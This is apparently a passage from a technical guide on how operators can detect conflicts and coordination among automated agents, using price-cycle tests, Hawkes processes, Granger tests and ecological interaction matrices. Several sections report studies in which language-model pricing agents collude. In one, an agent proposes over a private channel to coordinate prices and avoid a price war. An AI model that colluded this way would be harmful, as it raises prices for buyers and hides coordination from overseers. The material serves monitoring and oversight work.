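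The researchers tuned each method on 80% of the labelled data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the methods. The last row, calculated from the labels, shows the score for always giving the more common answer.

| Method | Western Australia | New South Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise is larger than average fall | 91.3 | 78.4 | 60.6 |
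| Median daily change is negative | 89.3 | 71.0 | 60.5 |
| Many big rises | 90.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 |
| Strong regular frequency (Fourier transform) | 90.1 | 80.7 | 60.5 |
| Smoothed price often crosses its average | 85.5 | 73.9 | 71.3 |
| Neural network for sequences | 99.3 | 89.6 | 74.6 |
| Neural network plus the simpler measures | 99.3 | 90.3 | 79.6 |
| *Always the more common answer* | *61.1* | *71.0* | *60.4* |

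The 60% scores in Germany are unimpressive compared with the last row. Those methods classified almost everything as "no cycle". German cycles were less regular than Australian ones, and their rises weren't always larger than their falls. The widely used test of a negative median change also failed in New South Wales, where it classified everything as a cycle.

Holt and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 examples by eye and then trying the method that counts big rises, which needs only two thresholds, the minimum size of a rise and the minimum number of rises. The simple methods came close to their best accuracy with a few dozen labels, while the neural networks needed several hundred. The *Replication Package (Version 2) for "Detecting Edgeworth Cycles"* (2023) contains code that trains and tests all ten methods on one region's data in less than 20 minutes.

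In the invented shop, each listing's price rises by nearly 20 twelve times a day, so counting the rises would work well. But if the shop saved only one price a day, at noon, Price-B's listing would always show 99.00 and the data would not show the cycle. Averaging hourly prices similarly hid the cycles within each day in Holt and colleagues' German data. An operator that has every price change should use them all.

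Detecting a cycle doesn't show whether it helps or hurts buyers. Profit margins were higher in quarters with cycles in both Australian states, but lower in Germany. For Germany, three of the ten methods found a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction.

Cycles can also begin as a way to end a price war. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that firms on an online marketplace lowered their prices by 16.93% when they started using repricing tools, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Software companies then developed strategies that regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. Cycling was still fairly rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

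### Language models as sellers

Fixed rules are easy to estimate, but an agent built on a language model may change its approach as it learns about its rival. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, using a simulated market where the cheaper seller gets every sale. One version received summaries of its own past results and revised its pricing plan every 25 periods. Over 2,000 periods, it earned 71–72% of the combined profit against each of four standard learning programs, mainly by adapting faster and undercutting them.

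This agent chose its prices at random from a plan, so the ratio of its price to its rival's would not have been constant. Late in the runs, it charged less than its rival in 57–60% of periods and more in 28–38%. An operator looking for undercutting by language models should therefore also count how often one agent charges less than the other.

A different version saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Two copies of it kept prices high, whereas two copies of the first version drove them down towards cost. Further experiments suggest that the information each version received mattered most. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects. Asking for a set of probabilities instead of a single price made little difference.

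The shop should therefore log what its pricing agents can see, as well as which model they run on. Giving Price-A a fuller price history may change its behaviour even if its instructions stay the same. Bichler and colleagues also found a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest, in which one agent sets a high price, its rival settles just below, and the first agent occasionally cuts its price briefly to win sales. A detector built for slow falls and sudden rises could easily miss those brief cuts.

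### Three readings of the same log

The prices alone don't show whether the sawtooth between 100 and 80 is normal competition, rivalry between two agents of one owner, or collusion.

| Reading | Owners | Evidence to look for | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal competition | Different | Prices fall close to cost and buyers benefit | Leave it alone |
| Self-defeating rivalry | Same | Sales move between the owner's listings and combined profit falls | Stop the agents reacting to each other |
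| Collusion | Different | Prices stay well above cost, and messages or settings aim to keep them there | Keep the records and get legal advice |

Suppose one shop owns both storefronts, sales are spread evenly over the cycle, and buyers always choose the cheaper storefront. Buyers then pay about 88.50 on average. If the item costs the shop 70, its profit per sale falls from 30 to 18.50, so the cuts pay off only if they increase total sales by at least 62%. To check this, the shop has to add up the sales of both storefronts, because a sale that one agent took from the other would otherwise look like a gain.

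Outside competitors complicate the estimate. If the cheapest of them charges 95, a storefront that undercuts it by 1% would drop to 94.05 anyway, so only the cuts from 94.05 to 80 come from the two agents undercutting each other. The simplest remedy is to have each agent ignore its owner's other listings.

If the owners are different, the next step is to find out the sellers' cost per item. If it is 78, the sawtooth takes their profit down to 2 per sale, which looks like hard competition. If it is 40, their profit never falls below 40 per sale. That deserves a closer look but doesn't prove collusion, since sellers of a scarce item can earn high margins without any understanding between them.

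Holt and colleagues explain that the law on price-fixing depends mainly on explicit communication, which a price log doesn't contain. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a British case in which online poster sellers used simple pricing algorithms to carry out a cartel agreement on Amazon. Their prices might have looked much the same if each seller had independently decided to match the others.

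### When nobody undercuts

A market without undercutting may still be unhealthy, since the sellers may be colluding to match prices, as the agents did in Anthropic's pricing game. In the runs with a private channel, one agent pointed out in the first round that everyone's wholesale cost was 10 and that a price war would only hurt their margins. It then offered to coordinate who would cover each part of the market.

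But matching prices aren't proof of collusion either. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price in a perfectly competitive market, just above 10 in this case. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes simulated markets with five language-model buyers and five sellers. In all five sessions, the sellers matched each other's asking prices every hour. Yet only one session reached a price ($97.13) well above the competitive level of $90, while the others traded between $86.68 and $90.50.

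The experimenters also erased some sellers' memories and messages. Those sellers read the public record of trades and went back to the same price. Restarting a pricing agent may therefore not change a price that all its competitors can see. This market was unusually favourable to stable prices, though, because each seller had only one lot to sell per hour and couldn't gain by undercutting.

An operator can identify parallel prices with a test from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which treats prices as converged if no two sellers differ by more than 5% of the lowest price for 100 periods in a row. The test doesn't measure how high the prices are, so it would also count a slow price war as converged. Two agents that started at 20.00 and took turns undercutting each other by one cent would reach 19.00 after 100 cuts, while staying within about a cent of each other.

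The operator therefore needs to compare prices with costs, or with prices in similar markets where the agents can't react to each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites research on German petrol stations that made such a comparison. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, but margins didn't change in areas with only one station. That makes it less likely that the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better.

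The agents' settings can provide further evidence. The Sling reports that repricing tools can follow strategies such as "match but do not undercut" and "avoid price wars". If many sellers choose those options, prices may stay high without the sellers contacting each other.

### Bids and queue priority

Agents can undercut each other wherever the best offer wins, and the same methods work for auctions. Sellers also coordinate in auctions, though not always profitably. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other, but they often made less total profit in the sessions with more collusion. An operator who looks only for unusually high profits would miss those cases.

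Buyers push the price up instead of down. Suppose Price-A and Price-B also bid for the same advertising slot, and each bids 1% more than the other's last bid. Both ratios are 1.01, and the bid doubles after 70 steps. If one agent drops out at its spending limit and starts again from a low bid, the log shows many small rises and then a sudden fall. Tests for Edgeworth cycles look for many small falls and then a sudden rise, so the operator has to reverse them.

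Agents that set their own priority in a job queue can keep raising it without penalty. If Report and Backup each always choose a priority number one higher than the other's, both soon reach the maximum. The queue then treats their jobs as equally urgent, and neither agent has gained anything. Since the numbers stop changing at that point, the operator should check whether a growing share of all jobs has the highest priority.

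## Inferring who affects whom from the timing of events

Agents can hinder each other without touching the same object. In the invented shop, for example, Backup's copying at noon slows the pages, and Scaler adds servers that don't help. Sorting the events by object won't link these two agents, but the operator can compare the times of their events. If Scaler is unusually active shortly after Backup runs, on many days, Backup may be affecting it through a chain of events that the log doesn't show.

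Network inference makes this comparison for all the agents at once. It produces a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent it seems to influence. An arrow means only that one agent's actions help to predict another's. That happens when agents conflict, but also when they cooperate or respond to the same outside event.

### Comparing forecasts

A Granger causality test compares two forecasts. To test whether Backup influences Scaler, the operator counts each agent's actions in every ten-minute interval. One model forecasts Scaler's next count from Scaler's own recent counts, and another also uses Backup's. If Backup's past counts improve the forecast by more than chance would explain, Backup "Granger-causes" Scaler. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski et al., 2026) adds that the improvement must remain when both models also use every other available series, such as the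 number of visitors. Even then, better prediction doesn't prove influence. The paper gives a pair of equations in which X drives Y and never the reverse, but X can be calculated exactly from Y's past, so the test wrongly reports that Y influences X. The equations contain no randomness, so the test may be prone to the same error with agents that follow fixed rules.

Transfer entropy replaces the forecast error with uncertainty, measured in bits. Schreiber proposed it in *Measuring Information Transfer* to separate information that passes between two systems from information they share because of a common history or common inputs. In the simplest version, the transfer entropy from Backup to Scaler is the uncertainty about Scaler's next interval given its current one, minus the uncertainty that remains once Backup's current interval is also known. Suppose each agent is active in half of all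 intervals, with no pattern of its own. Scaler's next interval then has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. If Scaler acts after 90% of the intervals in which Backup was active and after 10% of the others, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits. Transfer entropy can detect relationships that a straight-line forecast would miss, but it usually needs more data.

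### Hawkes processes

Cutting time into intervals loses the order of events within each interval. A Hawkes process, which A. G. Hawkes introduced in 1971, uses the exact times. Each agent has a rate of action that jumps when certain agents act and then fades:

λ_i(t) = μ_i(t) + Σ_j Σ_k α_ij exp(−β(t − t_jk))

The two sums run over every agent *j*, including *i*, and over each action *j* took before time *t*. The table gives made-up values for Saver's effect on Scaler.

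| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *i*, *j* | The agent that may respond, and the agent that may influence it | Scaler, Saver |
| λ_i(t) | Rate at which agent *i* acts at time *t* | Calculated below |
| μ_i(t) | Baseline: the rate without any recent influence, which may vary over the day | 0.2 per hour |
| t_jk | Time of agent *j*'s *k*-th action | 09:20 |
| α_ij | Jump in *i*'s rate right after an action by *j* | 2.4 per hour |
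| β | Speed at which the jump fades | 3 per hour, so it halves every 14 minutes |

Before Saver's cut at 09:20, Scaler acts at a rate of 0.2 per hour, or once every five hours on average. Right after the cut, the rate rises to 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6 per hour. By 09:40, a third of an hour later, it has fallen to 0.2 + 2.4 × exp(−1), or about 1.08 per hour. Scaler acts at 09:40. Saver's cut contributes 0.88 of the 1.08, so under the model there is an 82% probability that the cut triggered Scaler's change.

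Dividing α by β gives 0.8. *Uncovering Causality from Multivariate Hawkes Integrated Cumulants* (2016) interprets this ratio as the average number of actions by one agent that a single action by another directly triggers. If Scaler affects Saver just as strongly, one increase in servers leads on average to 0.8 cuts, which lead to 0.64 further increases, and so on. Each change to the server count that something else caused therefore results in an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, changes, including the original. If the ratio were 1, the expected total would be infinite.

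### Fitting the model

The operator has to estimate α, β and μ, usually by maximum likelihood. This method scores each set of values by adding up the logarithm of an agent's rate at every moment it acted, then subtracting the number of actions expected under those values over the whole period. A high rate therefore raises the score when the agent acts and lowers it when the agent doesn't. A computer searches for the values with the highest score.

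Scaler acts once in the hour after 09:00. If Saver has no influence, the best constant rate is one action per hour, and the score is log 1 − 1 = −1. With the values in the table, the score is about −0.81. The observed times are therefore only 1.2 times as likely with those values as with the constant rate, so this hour alone is very weak evidence of influence. Over fifty separate hours like this one, the times observed would be about 12,000 times as likely.

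Six agents have 36 possible values of α, and a thousand agents have a million. In an unrestricted fit, many of these would come out slightly above zero by chance, and the graph would connect nearly all the agents. Operators can avoid this by looking for a sparse solution, in which most values are exactly zero. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the sum of all the α values, so that an arrow stays in the graph only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. To choose the size of the penalty, the operator can fit the model to three weeks of logs with several different penalties and see which one best predicts the fourth week. A large graph will still contain some false arrows, so the operator also needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

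*Graphical Modeling for Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Nonparametric Link Functions* (Eichler, Dahlhaus and Dueck, 2016) proves that this graph has the same arrows as one built from Granger tests. Agent *j* does not Granger-cause agent *i* exactly when *j*'s effect on *i*'s rate is zero at every delay. The fitted model also estimates how strong and how fast each effect is.

### Counting which agent acts first

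An operator might compare how often Saver acts shortly after Scaler with how often Scaler acts shortly after Saver. A large difference suggests influence, but a small one doesn't rule it out. *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (Mossel and Sridhar, 2026) explains that when influence runs both ways, both counts rise and the difference may stay near zero. Influence runs both ways in a revert cycle, so this comparison could miss the most obvious conflict in the shop.

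The solution is to count triples as well. With *i* for Scaler and *j* for Saver, the operator adds the numbers of *iij* and *jii* sequences and subtracts twice the number of *iji* sequences. If the agents ignore each other, the three orders are about equally common and the total is near zero. If they strictly alternate, only *iji* occurs of the three, and the total is strongly negative.

This method is easy to program, tolerates slightly imprecise times, and can test a pair of agents even if others are missing from the log. It doesn't show which of the two influences the other. The proof that it works also assumes an observation period of (log *n*)^100 for *n* agents. For a thousand agents that is about 10^84 units of time, so the proof can't be used to decide how many weeks of logs to keep.

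### What the sign of an arrow means

In a Hawkes graph, a positive α means excitation (one agent's actions make another act more) and a negative α means inhibition (they make it act less). Both signs occur in cooperation and in conflict, so the sign alone doesn't distinguish the two.

| | Excitation | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Saver's cuts make Scaler add servers | Backup's lock keeps Report from finishing |
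| No conflict | Report finishes its files, so Backup archives them | One copy of Report produces the figures, so a second copy doesn't need to |

The sign can depend on which events the operator counts. While Backup holds the lock, Report completes fewer reports but may send more requests for the lock. The same conflict would then appear as inhibition in a model of completed reports and as excitation in a model of requests. It makes sense to treat completed reports and lock requests as separate event types. To decide whether an arrow represents a conflict, the operator has to check whether the affected agent's results got worse.

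Inhibition also needs a modified model. If Report's baseline is 2 completions per hour and Backup's lock has an α of −3, the formula gives a rate of −1 per hour, which is meaningless. The usual fix is a link function, such as one that replaces negative rates with zero. With a β of 3 per hour, Report's rate would stay at zero for about eight minutes and then climb back towards 2.

This small change complicates the estimation. Under ordinary excitation, every action is either spontaneous or triggered by an earlier one, but *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Hawkes Processes with self-excitation or inhibition* (2021) notes that this no longer holds under inhibition. An action that Backup prevented has no entry in the log. The calculation of expected actions must also exclude periods when the rate is zero. *Inference of multivariate exponential Hawkes processes with inhibition* (2022) gives the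 first exact method for several interacting processes with exponential fading, and a way to remove weak arrows.

The nearest commercial application is *Estimating Product Cannibalisation in Wholesale using Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Inhibition* (2022), which models how a sale of one product makes a sale of another less likely. Two agents that take each other's customers could produce a similar pattern in the logs.

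Inhibition is hard to detect in an agent that rarely acts. If Report runs once a night, a week of logs contains only seven chances to notice a missing report. The exponential curve also describes a lock poorly, because a lock blocks completely until its holder releases it. For Report and Backup, the waits and time-outs in the log are much better evidence than any fitted rate.

### Where false arrows come from

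Shared triggers are the most serious problem. If a scheduler starts Backup at midnight and a sales forecast at 00:01, the forecast follows Backup every night even though neither affects the other. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

Letting the baseline μ_i(t) vary by hour and day of the week solves part of the problem, because the model then accounts for Scaler being busy on weekday mornings. This doesn't help with irregular triggers. For example, if the shop updates the language model behind all six agents, they may all change their behaviour within minutes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of agents with one term for shocks that affect all of them, such as a poisoned software dependency, and a separate Hawkes term for harm that spreads between them. An operator can do something similar by logging updates,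 outages and sales campaigns as separate events.

An unlogged agent causes the same error when it triggers the actions of two logged agents. Suppose a marketing agent outside the log sends customers a discount code. Price-A adjusts its price in response, the discount brings in visitors ten minutes later, and Scaler adds servers to handle them. The log then seems to show Price-A influencing Scaler. A missing agent in the middle of a chain is a smaller problem, because the arrow between the two ends is still correct, only indirect. Butler and colleagues compare nine methods for inferring causes from time series, and seven of them assume that the data include every common cause.

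Coarse timestamps hide the order of events. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) gives the example of a small watershed where rain runs off within hours, and daily records would show the rain and the runoff as simultaneous. Scaler and Saver respond to each other within 20 minutes, so hourly counts could show that they are active together but not who responds to whom.

Regular polling, in which an agent checks something on a fixed schedule, can produce convincing false arrows. If Report checks the database every ten minutes and Price-A's own schedule has it check Listing B two minutes later, Price-A's check follows Report's thousands of times a month. A Granger test can avoid this mistake, because Price-A's own history already predicts its next check, provided the test looks back at least ten minutes. The Hawkes formula can't represent such a schedule through α,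 because it makes an agent's effect on itself strongest immediately after the agent acts. The operator should either put the schedule into the baseline or leave out routine checks and model only changes.

Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for such schedules in 223,317 comments from the first week of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Commentators had described these agents as checking in about every four hours. Eziz found a value of 0.03 on a scale from 0 (activity spread evenly over the four-hour cycle) to 1 (all activity at the same point in the cycle). But this scale measures whether agents were synchronised with one another, so thousands of agents could each keep a strict four-hour schedule and still score near zero if their starting times differed. Eziz also warns that the platform's ranking of posts, its limits on activity or batched execution could produce similar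 patterns in the timing of replies.

### Shuffling times within the hour

A null model can remove some of these false arrows. The operator takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure, such as the number of Saver's cuts that Scaler follows with an action within 30 minutes.
2. For each agent, object and hour, keep the number of actions but move them to random times within that hour.
3. Calculate the measure again, and repeat the shuffle a thousand times.
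4. Keep the arrow only if the real value is higher than in nearly all the shuffled logs.

Suppose Scaler acts within 30 minutes after 90 of Saver's 100 cuts, while the shuffled logs average 55 and never exceed 70. The operator keeps the arrow from Saver to Scaler. Suppose also that Price-A changes its price shortly after 80 of Scaler's 100 actions, but the shuffled logs average 78. Both agents are busy at the same hours, so the operator drops the arrow from Scaler to Price-A. An arrow for inhibition requires a real count that is unusually low compared with the shuffled logs.

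Random times also break up an agent's natural bursts, which can make an ordinary log look exceptional. It is safer to shift all of an agent's actions on one object within an hour by the same random amount, because this mostly preserves the gaps between them. Actions shifted past the end of the hour wrap around to its start.

Shuffling events within the hour doesn't remove the false arrow from Backup to the sales forecast. The two are one minute apart every night in the real log but not in the shuffled logs, so the arrow looks genuine. Swapping the forecast's events between nights would keep the schedule and remove this arrow, but it would also remove the arrow for a real effect that happened identically every night. If Backup always starts at midnight, no rearrangement of the log can separate its effect from the effect of midnight, so somebody has to move or pause Backup.

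Shuffling also misses slow effects. If Backup's copying affects the pages three hours later, shuffling events within an hour hardly changes the measure, and the operator may discard a true arrow.

### Conflicts in Open RAN mobile networks

Engineers face much the same problem in Open RAN, an approach to building mobile networks that lets different companies supply control applications for the same base stations. One type, called an xApp, adjusts the network on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to a second. One xApp might raise transmission power to speed up downloads while another lowers it to save energy. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that develops the specifications, recognises three kinds of conflict. The definitions below follow *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2024).

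| Kind | Definition | Equivalent in the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications control the same setting | Scaler and Saver both set the server count |
| Indirect | Two applications control different settings that affect the same performance indicator | Backup's copying and Scaler's server count both affect page speed |
| Implicit | One application's setting changes an indicator that leads another application to change its own setting | Backup's copying slows the pages, so Scaler adds servers |

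Other researchers define these types of conflict differently. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro et al., 2024) calls a conflict indirect if engineers can observe the dependency between the settings and implicit if they can't. Because definitions vary, it is risky to compare accuracy figures for implicit conflicts across studies.

PACIFISTA tests applications before deployment. It runs each one in a sandbox under several conditions and records how often the application chooses each setting and how well the network performs as a result. It then flags applications that share a setting or an indicator, and it scores the severity of each conflict by how much the two applications' records differ. Brach del Prever and colleagues tried it on a network emulator with one base station, six phones and eight applications.

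In one experiment, an application that maximised download speed ran alongside one that saved energy. The allocation of radio capacity swung back and forth between them, much as the server count does between Scaler and Saver. Download speed was about half what the speed application achieved alone, and the network used more capacity than with the energy application alone, so neither achieved its aim. A later comparison of what seems to be the same pair found a loss of 32%. Two applications with similar aims still caused a 16% loss for users.

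The severity score works better for conflicts between opposite aims than for resource contention. Two identical applications have identical records and score zero, even if they need the same exclusive resource. Report and Backup might look harmless by this measure because both take the lock and hold it.

### Reconstructing the conflict graph

Operators usually know which settings an application controls and which indicators it reads, because the application has to request access to them. Learning which settings affect which indicators is harder. Zolghadr and colleagues used a graph neural network, a model that learns by combining information from neighbouring points in a graph. They trained it on successive readings of settings and indicators. They then used what it had learned to calculate the correlation between every pair of quantities, and kept the links whose correlation was above a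 threshold.

In *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN*, Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network to place related settings and indicators close together. In *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) predicted each indicator from the settings, identified the most influential settings, and then estimated the effect of changing each one. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect.

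| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zolghadr and colleagues | 4 applications, 7 settings and 4 indicators, generated from formulas | F1 of 1 for the graph, with 450 samples and 600 rounds of training |
| Santos and colleagues | 10,000 samples from the same conflict model | F1 of 1 for the graph and for indirect and implicit conflicts |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1,000 simulated episodes with one base station and one phone | Effect sizes, but no score for finding conflicts |

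The perfect scores are weak evidence of how well these methods would work on real logs. Zolghadr and colleagues chose every setting at random, so no outside event could influence two settings at once. Live agents choose their settings in response to visitors, prices and one another, and those common causes are the main source of false arrows. Zolghadr and colleagues also used the correct links to pick their threshold, and Santos and colleagues used them to train their network. An operator would still be trying to discover those links.

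Sharma and colleagues also chose the settings at random, except that bandwidth limited one of them. They included a useful check, a placebo test that replaces a setting with an unrelated random variable to see whether the supposed effect disappears. But their explanation of the results is confusing. They define the p-value as the probability of seeing the effect if there were no causal relationship, and by that definition their values of 0.86 to 0.98 would be evidence against every effect they report. The values probably mean that adding artificial common causes barely changed the estimates.

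Better data are hard to get. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) explains that most xApps are not open source, so researchers generate synthetic conflicts instead. Even with perfect detection, the operator would still have to decide which conflicts to fix. In a simulation with four xApps, *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) grouped detected conflicts into episodes and weighed the benefits of intervening against the downsides. It recommended immediate action in only 19.8% of the episodes.

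The shop can still use the structure of these graphs. It already knows from its permissions which agents can change the server count or lock the database, and which ones read the page speed. It only has to estimate how a few settings affect a few indicators, which is a much smaller task than testing every agent against every other. An engineer can also check each link.

### Influence among language-model agents

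Several recent studies infer influence among agents built on language models, but none tests whether its method finds conflicts in the logs of deployed agents. Eziz's study of Moltbook uses such logs, but it measures how often and how quickly comments get direct replies.

*HawkesLLM* (2026) fits a Hawkes graph to the timing of events and uses it to choose which earlier messages a simulated agent should remember. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) uses a Hawkes process to determine when simulated email users become active. The second paper sets every influence between different agents to zero and reports that this works well enough, since the language models handle the responses. Neither study shows that an influence estimated from timing corresponds to real interference.

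When agents exchange text, its content is also evidence of who affects whom. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) applies transfer entropy to content by measuring how much better a language model predicts one participant's next post when given another participant's earlier posts. This could help when two agents write in a shared document or ticket, but it can't link Backup to Scaler, which exchange no messages.

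*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes whose messages an agent has seen (exposure) from the effect those messages had (influence). An operator who logs what each agent reads can use this distinction to rule out some causal links between agents. If Saver never reads anything that Price-A changes, either directly or through an indicator such as page speed, a correlation between them probably has another cause.

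A larger body of work looks for the agent or step that made a joint task fail. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) rebuilds a log as a graph of causes and traces the failure backwards. It outperformed eight other methods on the Who&When benchmark, but it looks for a single decisive mistake in a failed run, whereas Scaler and Saver may both complete every step correctly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) runs a step again and measures how the outcomes change, which is closer to a real test of cause, but it only works if the operator can replay the system.

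Until somebody tests these methods on deployment logs, an operator can try them on two agents it already knows affect each other. The shop knows this about Scaler and Saver from the reverts. It can give the method only the times at which the two agents acted, without the server count, and check whether the method finds that each agent affects the other. If it doesn't, the shop has little reason to trust what the method finds between Backup and Scaler.

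## Estimating an interaction matrix with methods from ecology

The timing of events can suggest that Backup affects Scaler, but not whether Scaler gets less done as a result. To answer a similar question about species that live together, ecologists track each population and estimate how much each species speeds up or slows down the growth of every other. The result is an interaction matrix, a table in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the effect of species *j* on species *i*. An operator could try to build the same kind of table for agents from the amount of work each one completes.

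The standard model for this is the generalized Lotka-Volterra model:

dx_i/dt = x_i (r_i + Σ_j a_ij x_j)

The left side is the speed at which the level of species *i* changes.

| Symbol | In ecology | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| x_i | Number of individuals of species *i* | Jobs finished per hour, for example |
| r_i | Growth rate when nothing is crowded | How fast the agent's output builds up from a low level |
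| a_ii | Crowding by its own kind, normally negative | The limit on the agent's own output |
| a_ij | Effect of species *j* on the growth of species *i* | Effect of agent *j*'s output on agent *i*'s |

A species on its own settles at the level where the bracket equals zero, which is −r_i/a_ii. Ecologists call this its carrying capacity.

### Choosing what to measure

In a fleet of agents, x could stand for jobs finished per hour, the budget an agent holds, or its share of a queue. It has to measure success rather than activity. If the invented shop counted changes to the number of servers, the revert cycle between Scaler and Saver would appear in the matrix as mutual benefit, because each agent prompts the other to act. If it instead measured how many minutes pages loaded fast for Scaler and how much money was saved for Saver, both entries would probably be negative.

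*Spectral properties and phase diagrams of sparse antagonistic random matrices* (2026) lists five kinds of interaction, defined by the signs of a pair's two matrix entries. The examples below come from the shop.

| Effect on the first agent | Effect on the second | Ecologists' name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | Competition | Report and Backup need the same lock |
| + | − | Predation | Price-A reads the price that Price-B has researched, undercuts it and takes the sale |
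| + | + | Mutualism | Price-A and Price-B reuse each other's stored price lookups |
| + | 0 | Commensalism | Price-A sells more when Scaler keeps the pages fast |
| − | 0 | Amensalism | Scaler misses its target when Backup's copying slows the pages, and Backup is unaffected |

Any pair with a minus sign could be a hidden conflict. Amensalism deserves particular attention in a fleet because the agent that causes the harm has no problem of its own to report. Papers differ on whether the row or the column represents the species that has the effect. *Spectral properties* uses the row. An operator should check a paper's convention before borrowing a formula from it.

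### The matrix for Report and Backup

Suppose Report and Backup now work through small jobs all day, and some of each agent's jobs need the database lock. Alone, Report finishes 50 jobs an hour and Backup finishes 40. When both run together, Report finishes 35 and Backup finishes 30. These levels are steady, so the bracket in each agent's equation must equal zero. If r is 1 per hour for both agents, the shop can work out the matrix one entry at a time, with Report as agent 1 and Backup as agent 2.

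| Situation | Equation | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 1 + 50 a₁₁ = 0 | a₁₁ = −0.02 |
| Backup alone | 1 + 40 a₂₂ = 0 | a₂₂ = −0.025 |
| Both running, Report's equation | 1 − 0.02 × 35 + 30 a₁₂ = 0 | a₁₂ = −0.01 |
| Both running, Backup's equation | 1 − 0.025 × 30 + 35 a₂₁ = 0 | a₂₁ ≈ −0.0071 |

Both a₁₂ and a₂₁ are negative, so the agents compete. The ratio of a₁₂ to a₁₁ is 0.5, so each job Backup finishes reduces Report's output by half a job. Backup's 30 jobs an hour therefore lower Report's output by 15 jobs an hour, from 50 to 35. Each job Report finishes reduces Backup's output by about 0.29 of a job.

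Steady levels determine only the ratio of each matrix entry to r, so changing r would change the entries without changing those two reductions. If r were 2 for Report, for example, a₁₁ would be −0.04 and a₁₂ would be −0.02, and Report would still settle at 50 jobs alone and 35 alongside Backup.

This makes it risky to compare entries from different rows. With r = 1 for both agents, Backup seems to do more harm than Report, since −0.01 is further from zero than −0.0071. But if r were 3 for Backup, a₂₁ would be about −0.021 and Report would seem to do more harm, although both agents would finish as many jobs as before. To find r, the shop has to see how quickly output recovers after a disturbance.

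### Estimating the entries from a changing log

Dividing the model's equation by x_i leaves the growth rate of x_i on the left side, which is the same as the rate of change of its logarithm:

d(ln x_i)/dt = r_i + Σ_j a_ij x_j

The right side is now a straight-line formula, so ordinary linear regression can estimate it. The operator takes four steps:

1. Divide the log into equal intervals and calculate every agent's level in each one.
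2. For one agent, take the change in the logarithm of its level from each interval to the next, and divide by the length of an interval.
3. Regress these growth rates on the levels of all the agents. The intercept is the agent's r, and the slopes are its row of the matrix.
4. Repeat for every other agent.

Suppose a few outages in the shop push Report and Backup away from their usual levels, and the log contains these three moments:

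| Report's level | Backup's level | Report's growth rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.1 |

Report's level is the same in the first two rows, but in the second, Backup's level is 20 higher and Report's growth rate is 0.2 lower, so a₁₂ is −0.2/20 = −0.01. Comparing the first and third rows in the same way gives a₁₁ = −0.02, and substituting both values into any row gives r = 1. If the log contained only steady hours, every row would be 35, 30 and 0, and infinitely many combinations of the three values would fit equally well.

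Real counts are much noisier. If jobs finish at random moments, a count of *n* jobs has a typical error of about √*n*, so the shop needs a count of about 100 to reduce the error to 10%. At 35 jobs an hour, Report takes nearly three hours to finish that many. By then, with r at 1, the two agents would have mostly recovered from the outage. Shorter intervals would show the recovery but make the counts noisier.

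This noise can also bias the result. Fisher and Mehta (2014), in *Identifying Keystone Species in the Human Gut Microbiome from Metagenomic Timeseries*, explain that regression assumes the levels on the right side of the formula are exact. With a single variable, errors in those levels pull the slope towards zero, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. A regression could therefore understate a conflict however long the log is.

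A level of zero causes another problem, because zero has no logarithm. Fisher and Mehta left out such points. An operator who did the same would discard the hours in which one agent completely blocked another, which are probably the best evidence of a conflict in the log.

Their method, LIMITS, is also designed to keep the matrix sparse. For each species, it splits the data at random into two halves and starts with a model in which the species affects only itself. It then adds other species one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves predictions for the second half, and stops when the improvement is too small to matter. It repeats this with many random splits and takes the median of the results, so an effect that appears in only a few splits comes out as zero.

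### How well ecologists recover a known matrix

The true matrix of a natural community is usually unknown, so most tests of these methods use simulations. Researchers choose a matrix, generate data from it and check how much of the matrix the method recovers.

LIMITS did well under ideal conditions. In a simulation of ten species with no measurement errors, run for 500 time steps from each of ten starting points, its estimated entries matched the true ones with an R² of at least 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. With measurement errors of up to 10%, it found 70–80% of the real interactions and correctly identified 60–80% of the pairs that didn't interact.

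The second range would be a problem in a large fleet. A hundred agents have 9,900 possible effects on one another. If 100 of those are real, then even with the best of these figures the operator would get 80 true effects mixed with 1,960 false ones.

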